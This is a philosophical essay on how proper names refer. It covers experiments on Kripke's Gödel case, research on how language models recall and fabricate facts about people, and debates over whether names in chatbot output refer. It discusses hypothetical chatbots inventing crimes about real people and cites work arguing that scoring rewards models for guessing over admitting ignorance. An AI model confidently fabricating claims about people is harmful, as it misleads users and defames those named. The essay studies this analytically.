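The argument from error relies on a judgment about who speakers are talking about. Most philosophers share Kripke's judgment, including many of his opponents. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues tested whether other people share it. They predicted that East Asians would be more likely than Westerners to give the descriptivist answer, because earlier psychological research had suggested that East Asians tend to sort things by similarity and Westerners by causes.

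They gave four short stories, in English, to undergraduates at Rutgers University in the United States and at the University of Hong Kong, and analyzed the answers of 31 Western and 41 Chinese students. One story closely followed Kripke's. They asked the students whom John, who knows Gödel only for the theorem, is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel": "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic", or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit.

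Guirado (2020) reports in *The Ambiguity Problem in Experimental Semantics* that 58 per cent of the American group and 29 per cent of the Chinese group chose the man who took the manuscript, the answer that fits the causal theory. For a similar story about a Chinese astronomer, Tsu Ch'ung Chih, the figures were 55 and 32 per cent. Around four in ten of the Americans gave the answer that Kripke thought obviously wrong. The disagreement within the groups matters as much here as the difference between them, which got most of the attention.

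In the other two stories, modeled on the Jonah example, the descriptions fit nobody, and the groups did not differ significantly. Machery and colleagues suggest that these stories may have been too long and complicated, or that both groups found it uncharitable to say that a speaker was talking about no one. If the second explanation is right, people may resist saying that a name refers to nobody even when they accept that a false description can make it refer to someone else, and they would be reluctant to say that the false biography in case C is about nobody.

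### What the question measured

Kirk Ludwig and Max Deutsch objected that the question could be read as being about either the speaker's referent, the person John has in mind, or the semantic referent, which the theories disagree about. A participant could agree with Kripke about the name and still answer "Schmidt", because John is interested in whoever proved the theorem.

Machery and two colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity in 2015. One new version asked whom John is actually talking about, "regardless of who he intends to be talking about". In another, John tells his roommate that Gödel probably won a huge number of awards for the proof. Schmidt is dead in the story, so John presumably has the famous man in mind, and both readings of the question should have the same answer. Western and East Asian participants differed again on both versions. In the awards story, about a quarter of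 Western participants and half of East Asian participants still chose the descriptivist answer. Guirado objects that John might wrongly assume that the real discoverer collected the awards. That is possible, but it seems a strained reading for half of a group to have adopted.

Toorman and Haukioja's *Semantics, Cross-Category Style* cites a 2021 meta-analysis of 13 studies with 4,691 participants. For Gödel stories in the original format, it estimated that 55 per cent of Westerners' answers were causal, compared with 36 per cent of East Asians'. But results varied a great deal between studies. Across all types of story, the researchers estimated that a new study could plausibly find anything from 35 to 77 per cent causal answers among Westerners and from 19 to 80 per cent among East Asians. They could not consistently explain most of this variation. A few studies made it clearer whose point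 of view the question was about, and these found more causal answers in both groups.

Some researchers have extended the comparison to children. *What is in a name* (2019) explains that young children need a task that doesn't ask them to reason about imaginary alternatives or about words. According to Toorman and Haukioja, the study claims that the cultural difference is already present in childhood.

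Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, argue that experiments should test how people use names, not what they think about reference. They prompted participants to produce their own language, a method called elicited production, and concluded that the results "count decisively against" classical description theories. They also asked participants to judge whether sentences were true, such as "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief and a liar" in a story where he has stolen the discovery he is famous for. On this and three similar tasks, between 81 and 96 per cent of answers fitted the causal theory.

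Toorman and Haukioja doubt that any of these stories measures what it is supposed to. The narrator tells participants that Gödel stole the proof, so they may just be repeating this when they say that "Gödel" refers to the thief. Or they may now associate the name with "the man who stole the proof", and then descriptivism would predict the same answer. To test the stories, Toorman and Haukioja replaced the names with invented or unfamiliar words for tools and games. A word for a tool presumably applies to things because of their function, not because of a chain of uses, so the causal theory should fail for these words. If the stories work, participants should therefore give few "causal" answers.

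In the second experiment, with 1,193 British recruits who each read one story, a clear majority gave the supposedly causal answer in ten of the twelve versions about tools and games. The original Gödel story did show a contrast, with 74 per cent giving that answer for the name, 49 per cent for a tool word and 31 per cent for a game word. But on the question about the thief and liar, the figures were 84, 69 and 83 per cent. Toorman and Haukioja argue that even if speakers also borrow the reference of tool words from one another, the stories would still not measure anything specific to names. The contrast in the Gödel story gives some reason to think that names make a difference, but the other results make it unsafe to read the percentages as support for Kripke.

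Survey answers are still relevant to reference, because what a name refers to depends entirely on how people use it. If everyone in some community used "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and corrected one another accordingly, the name would refer to Schmidt there. But a participant's opinion about John is at best indirect evidence of how people use names. People can follow a rule of their language without being able to state it, and a majority can misdescribe its own usage. A split of 55 to 45 may mean that speakers use names in two ways, or that they all use names the same way but interpret the question differently.

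In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from the variation. They think philosophers should stop using theories of reference to argue for conclusions about other things, as they often do. A company would be making this kind of argument if it used descriptivism to argue that its chatbot had said nothing false about Orwin.

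## What does a language model store about a person, and are fabricated claims part of it?

In every version of Mara Lind's biography, the chatbot had five stored descriptions, each with a weight in the cluster. A real language model has no stored list of sentences about Mara Lind and computes each answer afresh from its parameters. To apply the theory to a real chatbot, a descriptivist has to find something in the model that can serve as a description, and decide whether an accusation the model made up on the spot qualifies.

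### From a name to an answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, use the example prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors through a series of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part seems to hold much of what the model learned in training. The vector at the last token, here "is", determines the probabilities for the next token.

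Most accounts of how the model produces "German" go back to work from 2022 and 2023, including *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), by Mor Geva and colleagues. First, attention heads gather the tokens of the name into its last token, so that the vector at "Merkel" represents Angela Merkel in particular. Next, early feed-forward layers add information that training has linked to that name, a step called enrichment. Information about the requested attribute then reaches the last token of the prompt, where attention heads extract that attribute from the enriched name. This gives "German" a high probability, so the model usually outputs it.

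To check that enrichment mattered, Geva and colleagues replaced the name's vector with versions from earlier layers. The heads then extracted the right attribute up to 50 per cent less often. The researchers also found that the right attribute ranked, on average, only about 1,000th among the tokens that the enriched vector promoted, but ranked first in what the heads passed on. The vector promotes many tokens at once, and the question helps to select one of them.

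Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the order of these steps in four small open models by copying vectors from one prompt's run into another's and checking whether the answer changed. Suppose the model is completing a prompt about the capital of France, and the copied vector comes from the last token of a prompt about the language of Japan. Copying it in the middle layers most often produced "French", the language of the country in the original prompt. Copying it in late layers most often produced "Japanese". So these models determined what kind of answer to give before they determined which subject it was about, although information about the country was available at its own token from the earliest layers. His prompts covered countries, chemical elements and word forms, so people's names might behave differently.

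Hochman and colleagues correct the older account of where a model stores facts. They passed the vector for "Angela Merkel" through only some of the layers and filled in the others from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary for that answer. Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one other set of layers could also produce the answer. A fact about Merkel is therefore spread over many parts of the network, with backups.

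Several facts linked to a name can also answer the same question. A person may have had one employer in 2010 and another in 2020, and the model has to select between them when asked about her job. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that a date in the prompt affects the answer in two ways, by changing the vector at the name and by acting directly on the last token of the prompt. For most questions, the date affected the answer in both ways.

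A stored description is therefore best understood as a disposition. For example, the network tends to answer "German" to a wide range of questions about Merkel's language. This resembles the cluster theory, since many properties are attached to one name, but it does little to support descriptivism, because Kripke also accepted that speakers associate many properties with a name. The recall experiments show how the network gets from a name to a property. They don't show that the properties determine which person the name refers to.

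### Familiar and unfamiliar names

If training has linked almost nothing to a name, a model has little to recall about the person. It can then decline to answer or make something up, and researchers have found part of the mechanism that determines which it does.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's small Gemma 2 models. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's vectors down into many simpler features, they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names for basketball players, films, cities and songs. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated one of the features for unknown names.

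They then steered the model by artificially strengthening these features. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the 2-billion-parameter chat model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also refuse a question about a famous player. With the known-name feature turned up, it invented facts about "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer a question about. Turning up the unknown-name feature also made the heads that extract attributes pay less attention to the name. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

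*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside a chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". In a chat, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. According to the paper, "can't answer" features are on by default in a chat, and features for familiar names and topics, such as "Michael Jordan", turn them off. They stay on for "Michael Batkin". When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

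But a model can recognize a name without having stored a particular fact about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about the less well-known Josh Batson, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about him too. They warn that they had to use large interventions and that some didn't work as expected (activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan), so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

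*Contrastive Projection* (2026) paired real inventors and scientists with made-up ones, such as "Halvard Kessler", in identical sentences and translated the small Phi-2 model's internal vectors into words. Real names brought up associated facts, such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie, while made-up names brought up only fragments of names. The model's claims about Kessler's invention therefore came from the rest of the sentence and from what usually follows such sentences. The model could be as confident in those claims as in facts it recalled, so confidence alone didn't distinguish fabrication from recall.

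### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason to expect language models to invent facts, even if every sentence in their training text is true. The paper builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023).

Suppose a training text states Einstein's birthday four times, Marie Curie's four times, and the birthdays of two private people once each. Two of the ten statements give a fact that appears only once, so the *singleton rate* is 20 per cent. A method due to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate how likely the next birthday question, drawn in the same way, is to concern someone whose birthday isn't in the text. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so a guess will be right about once in 365 times. A model that always answers will therefore get roughly 20 per cent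 of questions drawn this way wrong. These errors concern people whose birthdays aren't in the text. The model may have memorized the two birthdays that appear once, which are used only to estimate how often questions about missing birthdays will come up.

Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate. The theorem allows for this. Let s be the singleton rate, N the number of training examples, and E the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

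error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the actual frequencies. If s is 0.2, E is 364 and δ is 0, a hundred million examples give a minimum error rate of about 18 per cent, but a million give only about 8 per cent. (The bound in the 2023 paper could also become empty. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this happens with a large enough body of text unless the facts meet a further condition of regularity.)

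A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", so hallucination isn't inevitable. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small, and that developers then reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this penalty in the question. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

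This argument works better for birthdays than for crimes. Most solicitors have never stolen from a client, so a well-calibrated guess about an unfamiliar solicitor would be that she hasn't either. A model is more likely to invent a theft when the question assumes some wrongdoing. If a user asks why Dana Orwin lost her licence, theft from a client is a plausible continuation, whoever she is.

### Stored errors and inventions

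The Kalai paper opens with a fabricated claim of the kind its theory predicts. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. This suggests the model stores no description of the form "Kalai was born on such a date", since its answer changes with the random choice of tokens.

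Other errors stay the same when the model is asked again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly, and called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. One detection method, which looks for disagreement between repeated answers, did no better than chance on many of the self-consistent errors. If the trend holds for questions about people, a larger share of the mistakes that remain in better models will be stored ones.

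The source of stored errors is less clear. A model can repeat a mistake that is common in its training text, which Kalai and colleagues mention as a further source of error. But when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that widely repeated falsehoods aren't the main cause. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that "stubborn" errors arise when a model fits sparse or noisy patterns in its training text too closely. For a little-known person, one or two pages might be enough to produce such an error.

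On the cluster version, a stored error helps determine whom a name refers to, because it is one of the speaker's descriptions. An invention that would be gone on the next attempt doesn't affect the reference. It is only a claim about whoever the name already refers to, if it refers to anyone.

Without this restriction, the theory gives absurd results. Suppose that three users ask the same question about Orwin and receive three different invented careers, each of which happens to fit a different solicitor. If the inventions had votes, the name could refer to a different woman in each reply, and only because the system had picked different tokens at random. Kripke's first thesis also limits the cluster to what the speaker believes, and an answer that varies in this way is a poor candidate for a belief. (A stable answer might not be one either.)

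In case C of Mara's biography, her name referred to nobody because the three invented details outweighed the two true ones. This assumed that the model would give the same invented details every time. If they change from one attempt to the next, only the radio programme and the city are left as descriptions. Both are true of Mara, so she scores 1, and the accusation is false of her. Karpathy's name likewise still refers to him. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote the ImageNet paper, but nothing suggests that the model had switched to talking about any of them. Even if it attributed the paper to Karpathy every time, its many correct descriptions of him should easily outweigh the wrong one.

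Case B, in which the details came from a namesake, is a more realistic case of stored error. The model builds its vector for a name from the name's tokens, which are the same for two people called Mara Lind. Unless something else in the text distinguishes the two women, enrichment could plausibly bring in facts about both. No experiment described here tested this on a pair of namesakes, but models do have trouble with ambiguous names. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) found that even when the models they tested had the relevant knowledge, they chose the right reading of such a name 85 per cent of the time on average, and as little as 75 per cent when the prompt gave few clues.

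The name Orwin is probably unfamiliar to any model. If so, the model has no stored descriptions for the name, and the theft can't supply one. The only descriptions come from the user's question, such as "the solicitor I'm about to hire". The name then refers to Orwin if the question says enough to single her out, and otherwise to nobody. Either way, the accusation isn't true of the other solicitor. It could be true of her only if the other solicitor's career had a lasting effect on how the model answers questions about that name.

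### Testing whether an error is stored

To find out which kind of error a chatbot has made, one can repeat the question, then reword it, then ask about things that would follow if the claim were true. Each attempt needs a new conversation, so that the model doesn't build on its earlier answers. Web search should be off, or the answer may come from a page the system has just found. Rewording could mean asking for a short biography of Orwin or for her disciplinary record. If the claim is that she lost her licence, one can ask when she lost it, which body took it away, and whether she can represent a client next month. A model with a stored description should give consistent answers across conversations. If it is inventing, the year and the reason will probably keep changing, and some answers will describe her as still practising.

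How many answers have to agree is partly a matter of choice. If a model gives an answer with probability p each time, the chance that 15 further samples all repeat it is p to the power of 15. That is about 46 per cent for an answer it gives 95 per cent of the time, and under 4 per cent for one it gives 80 per cent of the time. By the standard of Tan and colleagues, the second answer would almost always count as inconsistent, though it seems reasonable to say the model has stored something. The result also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At a temperature of 1, a model might give two one-token answers with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. At 0.5, the setting Tan and colleagues used, these become about 84 and 16 per cent.

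A model can have the right information and still answer a reworded question wrongly. People also make such mistakes when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls such errors in models semantic illusions and distinguishes them from confabulation, in which the model fills a gap in its information. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies models that answer a question correctly but get a paraphrase of it wrong. It treats the inconsistency as a practical signal because it is hard to establish directly whether a model "knows" a fact. A model's answers may also vary because it has stored facts about two people with the same name and switches between them, in which case neither set of facts is invented.

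Small models are so inconsistent that the test may not reveal much about them. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) gave the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 several paraphrases of each question and took its most probable answer to each, which removes the effect of random sampling. The answers still agreed only 23.8 per cent of the time. Flouro and Chadwick use "hallucination" only for unstable errors like these and attribute stable errors to bias or missing knowledge, so a stored accusation isn't a hallucination by their definition. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026), about 81 per cent of sampled answers were wrong on average, even on questions that the model could sometimes get right.

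Figures for errors about people are scarcer, and they don't cover the strongest models of 2026. *FactNet* (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about facts that connect people and organizations. Without search, the model got 31.7 per cent of the English questions wrong and declined to answer 2.5 per cent. These figures don't show how many of the errors it would repeat if asked again. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) checks generated autobiography against the records of a real woman's life, and reports no earlier benchmark that used a verified life record as its standard.

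A model may also answer consistently because it makes the same guess each time. Suppose a chatbot says in every conversation that Mara Lind was born in Oslo. If it gives the same birthplace for "Kari Lind" and "Mara Berg", names the tester made up, it is probably relying on what it learned about people with Norwegian names in general. If it attributes a fraud conviction to Mara Lind every time, and never to the made-up names, the conviction is much more likely to be a description stored under her name.

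## What gives the names in a model's output their reference?

Storing a fraud conviction under the name "Mara Lind" isn't enough to make the name in a model's output refer to the radio host, to her namesake or to anyone else. Philosophers disagree about what would make it refer to someone, and especially about whether a system that has only processed text can inherit a name's reference from the people who wrote the text.

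### A text message about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a picnic at which ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem, but the ants haven't said anything.

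Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that credited Peano with Gödel's proof. His only substantial belief about Peano is therefore true of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen think Luke's "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he picked up the name from other people, through the article, and their use of it goes back to Peano. They then imagine a language model that trains on the same article and produces the same sentence, and ask whether the model is more like Luke or more like the ants.

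One reason to think a model is like the ants is that its only input is strings of symbols, and nothing in the shape of a string connects it with a man. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in training text have a history, because people wrote them and used "Peano" for Peano. A model can't inspect that history, but neither can Luke, who is wrong about where it leads. In an earlier version of the paper, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) asked whether a model belongs to a linguistic community that uses the name for Peano. In the 2024 version, they ask whether the model's use goes back to Peano through the right kind of causal chain. Their only reason to think it does is provisional, namely that chatbots use language in apparently ordinary ways, and they don't claim to have settled the matter. They also mention a proposal by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald on which a model's words can refer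 even if it belongs to no speech community.

If the model is like Luke, its sentence is about Peano and is false, even though the only thing the model has learned about Peano is true of someone else.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen that shows and sends text. If he learned to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human and can presumably intend to use words as his correspondents do, so his case doesn't show that a system without intentions could refer.

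### Can training replace an intention?

Kripke required that someone who learns a name intend to use it for whoever the teacher used it for. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention can be very slight. Young children use names successfully without thinking explicitly about speech communities, so an implicit tendency to follow other people's usage must be enough. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such a tendency.

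Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce refer anyway. He separates learning a name from using it later. Later uses need no particular intention, because people mostly use names automatically, and a name keeps its reference unless they decide to change it. When a speaker first learns a name, however, something has to ensure that she will use it with the reference it already has. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that training does it in models, because developers build them to use words the way they are used in the training text. Kripke added the intention to exclude cases like someone hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to an aardvark, which a system built to imitate existing usage can't decide to do.

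Koch gives the example of Martha, who has heard only one thing about Barack Obama, the falsehood that he was not born in the United States. When she repeats it, she is still talking about Obama. On Koch's account, a model can likewise refer to a person named in its training text, so a confident error about that person is a false claim about them.

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), objects to Mandelkern and Linzen that a word's history does not by itself explain what the word refers to. In his main example, H2O has been present throughout the history of the word "water", but so has oxygen, since every water molecule contains it, and "water" does not refer to oxygen. The history can explain why the word refers to H2O rather than to some liquid that nobody on Earth has come across, but not why it refers to H2O rather than to oxygen. Ostertag considers adding that ordinary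 speakers defer to chemists, but chemists also use "water" for different things in different contexts.

For names, Ostertag relies on Kripke's requirement of an intention, but a version of his argument about water also applies to them. Gödel is part of the history of the sentence that Luke read, since nobody would have written about the incompleteness of arithmetic if nobody had proved it. An explanation of why Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano rather than Gödel therefore has to specify which part of this history matters. Kripke's answer is that each speaker intended to use the name as the previous speaker did. Mandelkern and Linzen require "the right kind" of chain, so they concede that something must select the relevant part of the history, and Koch uses an account of training to try to explain what does. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models had the relevant intentions,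 or if reference turned out not to require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

Even if Koch is right, his account applies only to names that occur in the training text. Training can't continue an earlier use of "Dana Orwin" if the name never occurs there, and it has two uses to continue if the text uses the name for two women.

### Words that the speaker doesn't understand

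Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), agrees with Koch's conclusion but thinks there is an easier way to reach it. He uses J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, in which a speaker produces words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not the speaker understands them. Someone who knows no Swahili except that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" a verb can say "Mbwa anabweka". The sentence still means that the dog barks, and it can be true even though the speaker doesn't understand it. Dust that settled on a counter in the same shape would not form words, because grammar had nothing to do with how the shape arose. Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that the names they produce refer to whatever those names refer to in the language.

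Green also doubts Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models represent words as vectors, which is probably not how people learn them, and can't look at a beach ball and describe it. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that his claim was about what developers build models to do, not how models do it. A person who can't see the beach ball can still learn its owner's name.

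Koch makes two objections to Green's own proposal. The first is that a phatic act requires an intention after all. If a competent English speaker's cough sounds exactly like "go", she has not said the word. This counterexample seems weak, because grammar shapes a model's output but not a cough. The second objection is better. Suppose Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and says it aloud, and, unknown to him, someone has that name. He is competent in English grammar but has not referred to this person, so grammar alone can't connect a speaker with the bearer of a name.

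Green and Koch agree that when a model makes a false claim using Peano's name, the claim is about Peano. Their dispute matters more for names that a model makes up. If a user asks for examples of solicitors who stole from their clients, a model may invent a plausible full name that happens to belong to a real, honest solicitor. By the reasoning of the Buguhajorishka case, the model's sentence isn't about her. If a name referred to her just because it is her name in the language, the sentence would be about her, and false.

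Green discusses names with two bearers, such as "Aristotle", which names both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. He thinks the name is ambiguous in the model's output if the training text contains many uses of it for each man. Context often settles which man a sentence is about, for example when the text mentions the doctrine of the four causes, but sometimes nothing does. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar ambiguity in "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about a fruit or a bird. They point out that a model's internal vectors for an ambiguous word form a separate cluster for each sense, and that neighboring sentences also help settle which sense is meant.

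In case B, the book, the birth year and the conviction come from the namesake of Mara Lind the radio host. Inherited reference doesn't automatically make the radio host the subject of the accusation, because training text about both women would give the name two histories. A causal theorist needs some further fact to choose between them, just as a descriptivist needs a way to weight the descriptions.

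### Names as descriptions, and what the designers wanted

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models join chains of communication. In his view, training treats what people wrote only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences. He compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, where what Kant and Ayer meant by their sentences makes no difference to the count. He concludes that ChatGPT, having no connection to other people's intentions, treats names roughly as descriptions, so Searle's theory would be more or less correct about its language.

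Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's answers to his questions about how it works. Such answers are about as good evidence as the public documentation they draw on. The comparison with counting is also doubtful, because a model, unlike someone who only counts occurrences of the word "and", produces names in new sentences, and does so because people used those names in its training text. Koch could repeat his reply to Green here, that training can preserve a way of using a name whatever the internal mechanism.

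If Wheeler is right about names, however, the cluster theory fits at least one kind of speaker. The model that has read only Luke's article has one description for "Peano", and that description is true of Gödel. On his account, then, its "Peano" refers to Gödel and its sentence is true. This is the reference shift that Kripke thought absurd in people. An ordinary chatbot has plenty of correct descriptions of Peano, so even on Wheeler's account its "Peano" refers to Peano and the sentence is false. Wheeler also presents Searle's cluster as shared by speakers of a language, each of whom knows part of it. A model trained on much of the web may come closer to having the whole cluster than any one speaker does. For famous people, the shared cluster will nearly always fit the right person, so descriptivism makes a difference mainly for people about whom little has been written.

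When Wheeler asked ChatGPT how it interprets the name "Tom Jones", it answered that it ranks likely interpretations by how common they are and by clues in the question. "Tom Jones sang" points to the Welsh singer, and "Tom Jones wrote *The Fantasticks*" points to the lyricist. People use such clues too, but this doesn't make descriptivism true of them, because a description can help someone work out which Tom Jones a speaker means without being what makes the name refer to him.

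Wheeler adds the designers' purpose, which Searle's theory lacks. A thermostat's reading of "70.3" can be true, although the thermostat has no intentions, because its makers designed it to show the temperature. He argues that designers built language models to produce true sentences that are relevant to a query, and that this purpose makes the outputs true or false instead of merely interpretable. He agrees with Koch that human writing is essential. If an accidental duplicate of ChatGPT came into existence without anyone training it on anything, its outputs would not be true.

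A chatbot's purpose is to answer the user's question, so when the question is about Dana Orwin, this purpose makes "Dana Orwin" refer to her again. A reply that is true only of someone else is then an error about Orwin. The name would not refer to Orwin if the purpose were only to produce true sentences, because the accusation is true of the other solicitor. A thermostat can be wrong in the same way as the chatbot. If an electrician mistakenly connects the display in the hall to a sensor in the kitchen, the number is correct for the kitchen, but the display is wrong because it is supposed to show the temperature in the hall.

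Another of Wheeler's examples supports this. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. Each filled in his own form at their bank, and the bank's computer uses those forms to send automatic messages to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, though no one at the bank has either in mind. If the bank mixed up their records and sent the father a message with the son's balance, "Samuel" would still refer to the father, and the balance would be wrong. The name's reference is therefore determined by the form rather than by the descriptions in the bank's records.

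A descriptivist who accepts this has to treat a model's descriptions as its means of finding the right answer, not as what determines whom the answer is about. The account then matches Koch's on most errors. The designers' purpose is less useful for settling reference when nobody has asked about a particular person. If a model mentions a "Dr Lind" in passing, its general purpose of producing true and relevant sentences doesn't determine which Lind the name refers to.

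### Files with the wrong information in them

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend another account in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). As Koch describes their method, they take theories of human reference and remove whatever belongs only to human communication. In their sixth chapter they apply this method to names, using the idea of a mental file, a store of information that a thinker keeps about one thing. A file is about the thing it serves to collect information on, even if some of that information is wrong. A credit-scoring system can therefore produce a score for Lucie, a loan applicant, even though some of its information doesn't fit her. The score is a mistake about Lucie, not a correct score for whoever fits the information better.

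This seems right for a bank, which has an application form or account number to connect the file with its customer. For most people, a language model has only the tokens of the name, which two women called Mara Lind share. One could say that the model has one file with information from both women, or two files under one label. If it has one, the file theory doesn't settle whom the file is about until someone specifies which source counts. Koch similarly suggests, based on Evans's theory, that a name in a model's output refers to the dominant source of the information that the writers of the training text associated with the name. The name could therefore refer to the namesake if most of the text is about her.

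### Meaningless output

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argued in 2025 that the outputs of language models are meaningless. On this view, the model's sentence about Peano is like the trail the ants left. Neither that sentence nor the accusation against Orwin would be false, because marks without meaning can't be false.

This seems to excuse every error a chatbot makes, but it also means that nothing a chatbot says is true, even when it gives the correct boiling point of water. If the chatbot withdrew the accusation against Orwin, the withdrawal would be as meaningless as the accusation. Users would still acquire false beliefs. If someone read "Orwin stole from a client" in the sand, took it for a message and believed it, they would be wrong about Orwin, even though nobody had told them anything.

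Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* gives a reason to resist this view. If a model writes a biography of Peano that is partly right and partly wrong, and "Peano" refers to nobody, we can't call the right parts true or the wrong parts false. Checking what models produce would become a dispute over readers' interpretations. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't prove the view wrong, since the marks could have no meaning even if that is unwelcome to fact-checkers.

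Baggio and Murphy, however, object to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of language users, not by connections between words and the world. They think that people, not words, refer to things, and that models lack the mental equipment to do so. On this view, the difference between Luke's message and the ants' trail lies in how we respond to them, since we suspect that someone meant something by the message. They also object that models process tokens, which needn't have a history of use. One tokenizer, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". An unusual surname may be split just as oddly, but this seems a minor difficulty, because a handwritten name has a history as a name even though its letters don't.

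Baggio and Murphy suggest that a model's output can be *about* a subject without referring to it, which would keep fact-checking possible. On this view, the output is about whatever the same claims would be about if a human had made them. The model's sentence about Peano is then about Peano, and we can assess it as false. But we still need to explain whom a human speaker would be talking about. If a person had merged the records of two women called Mara Lind, someone who accepted the cluster theory for people would say that the speaker was talking about the namesake.

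The table applies these views to two errors. The first is the sentence about Peano produced by the model that has read only Luke's article. The second is the fraud accusation in case B, where the user asked about the radio host.

| View | Whom "Peano" refers to | Verdict on the sentence about Peano | Verdict on the accusation in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name inherits its reference from the training text | Peano | false | false, if the question settles which Mara Lind it is about |
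| The name has its ordinary meaning in the language | Peano | false | false, on the same condition |
| The name refers to whoever fits the model's descriptions | Gödel | true | true of the namesake |
| The designers' purpose decides, if the user asked about Peano | Peano | false | false |
| Words don't refer, but output can be about people | no one, though the sentence is about Peano | false | false, if a person's answer would be about the radio host |
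| Output is meaningless | no one | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |

Only the third view makes either error true. But when the name has two bearers, the first two views also depend on the question, and neither yet includes an explanation of how a question could determine which bearer the name refers to.

### The name in the user's question

When the user asks "Is Dana Orwin a good solicitor?", the chatbot may answer "She lost her licence for taking a client's money". The answer contains no name, only pronouns. The training text uses "she" for countless different women, so the word can't have inherited its reference to Orwin from those uses. The model has no stored descriptions for "she" either. The pronoun refers to a particular woman only because it refers back to the name in the question.

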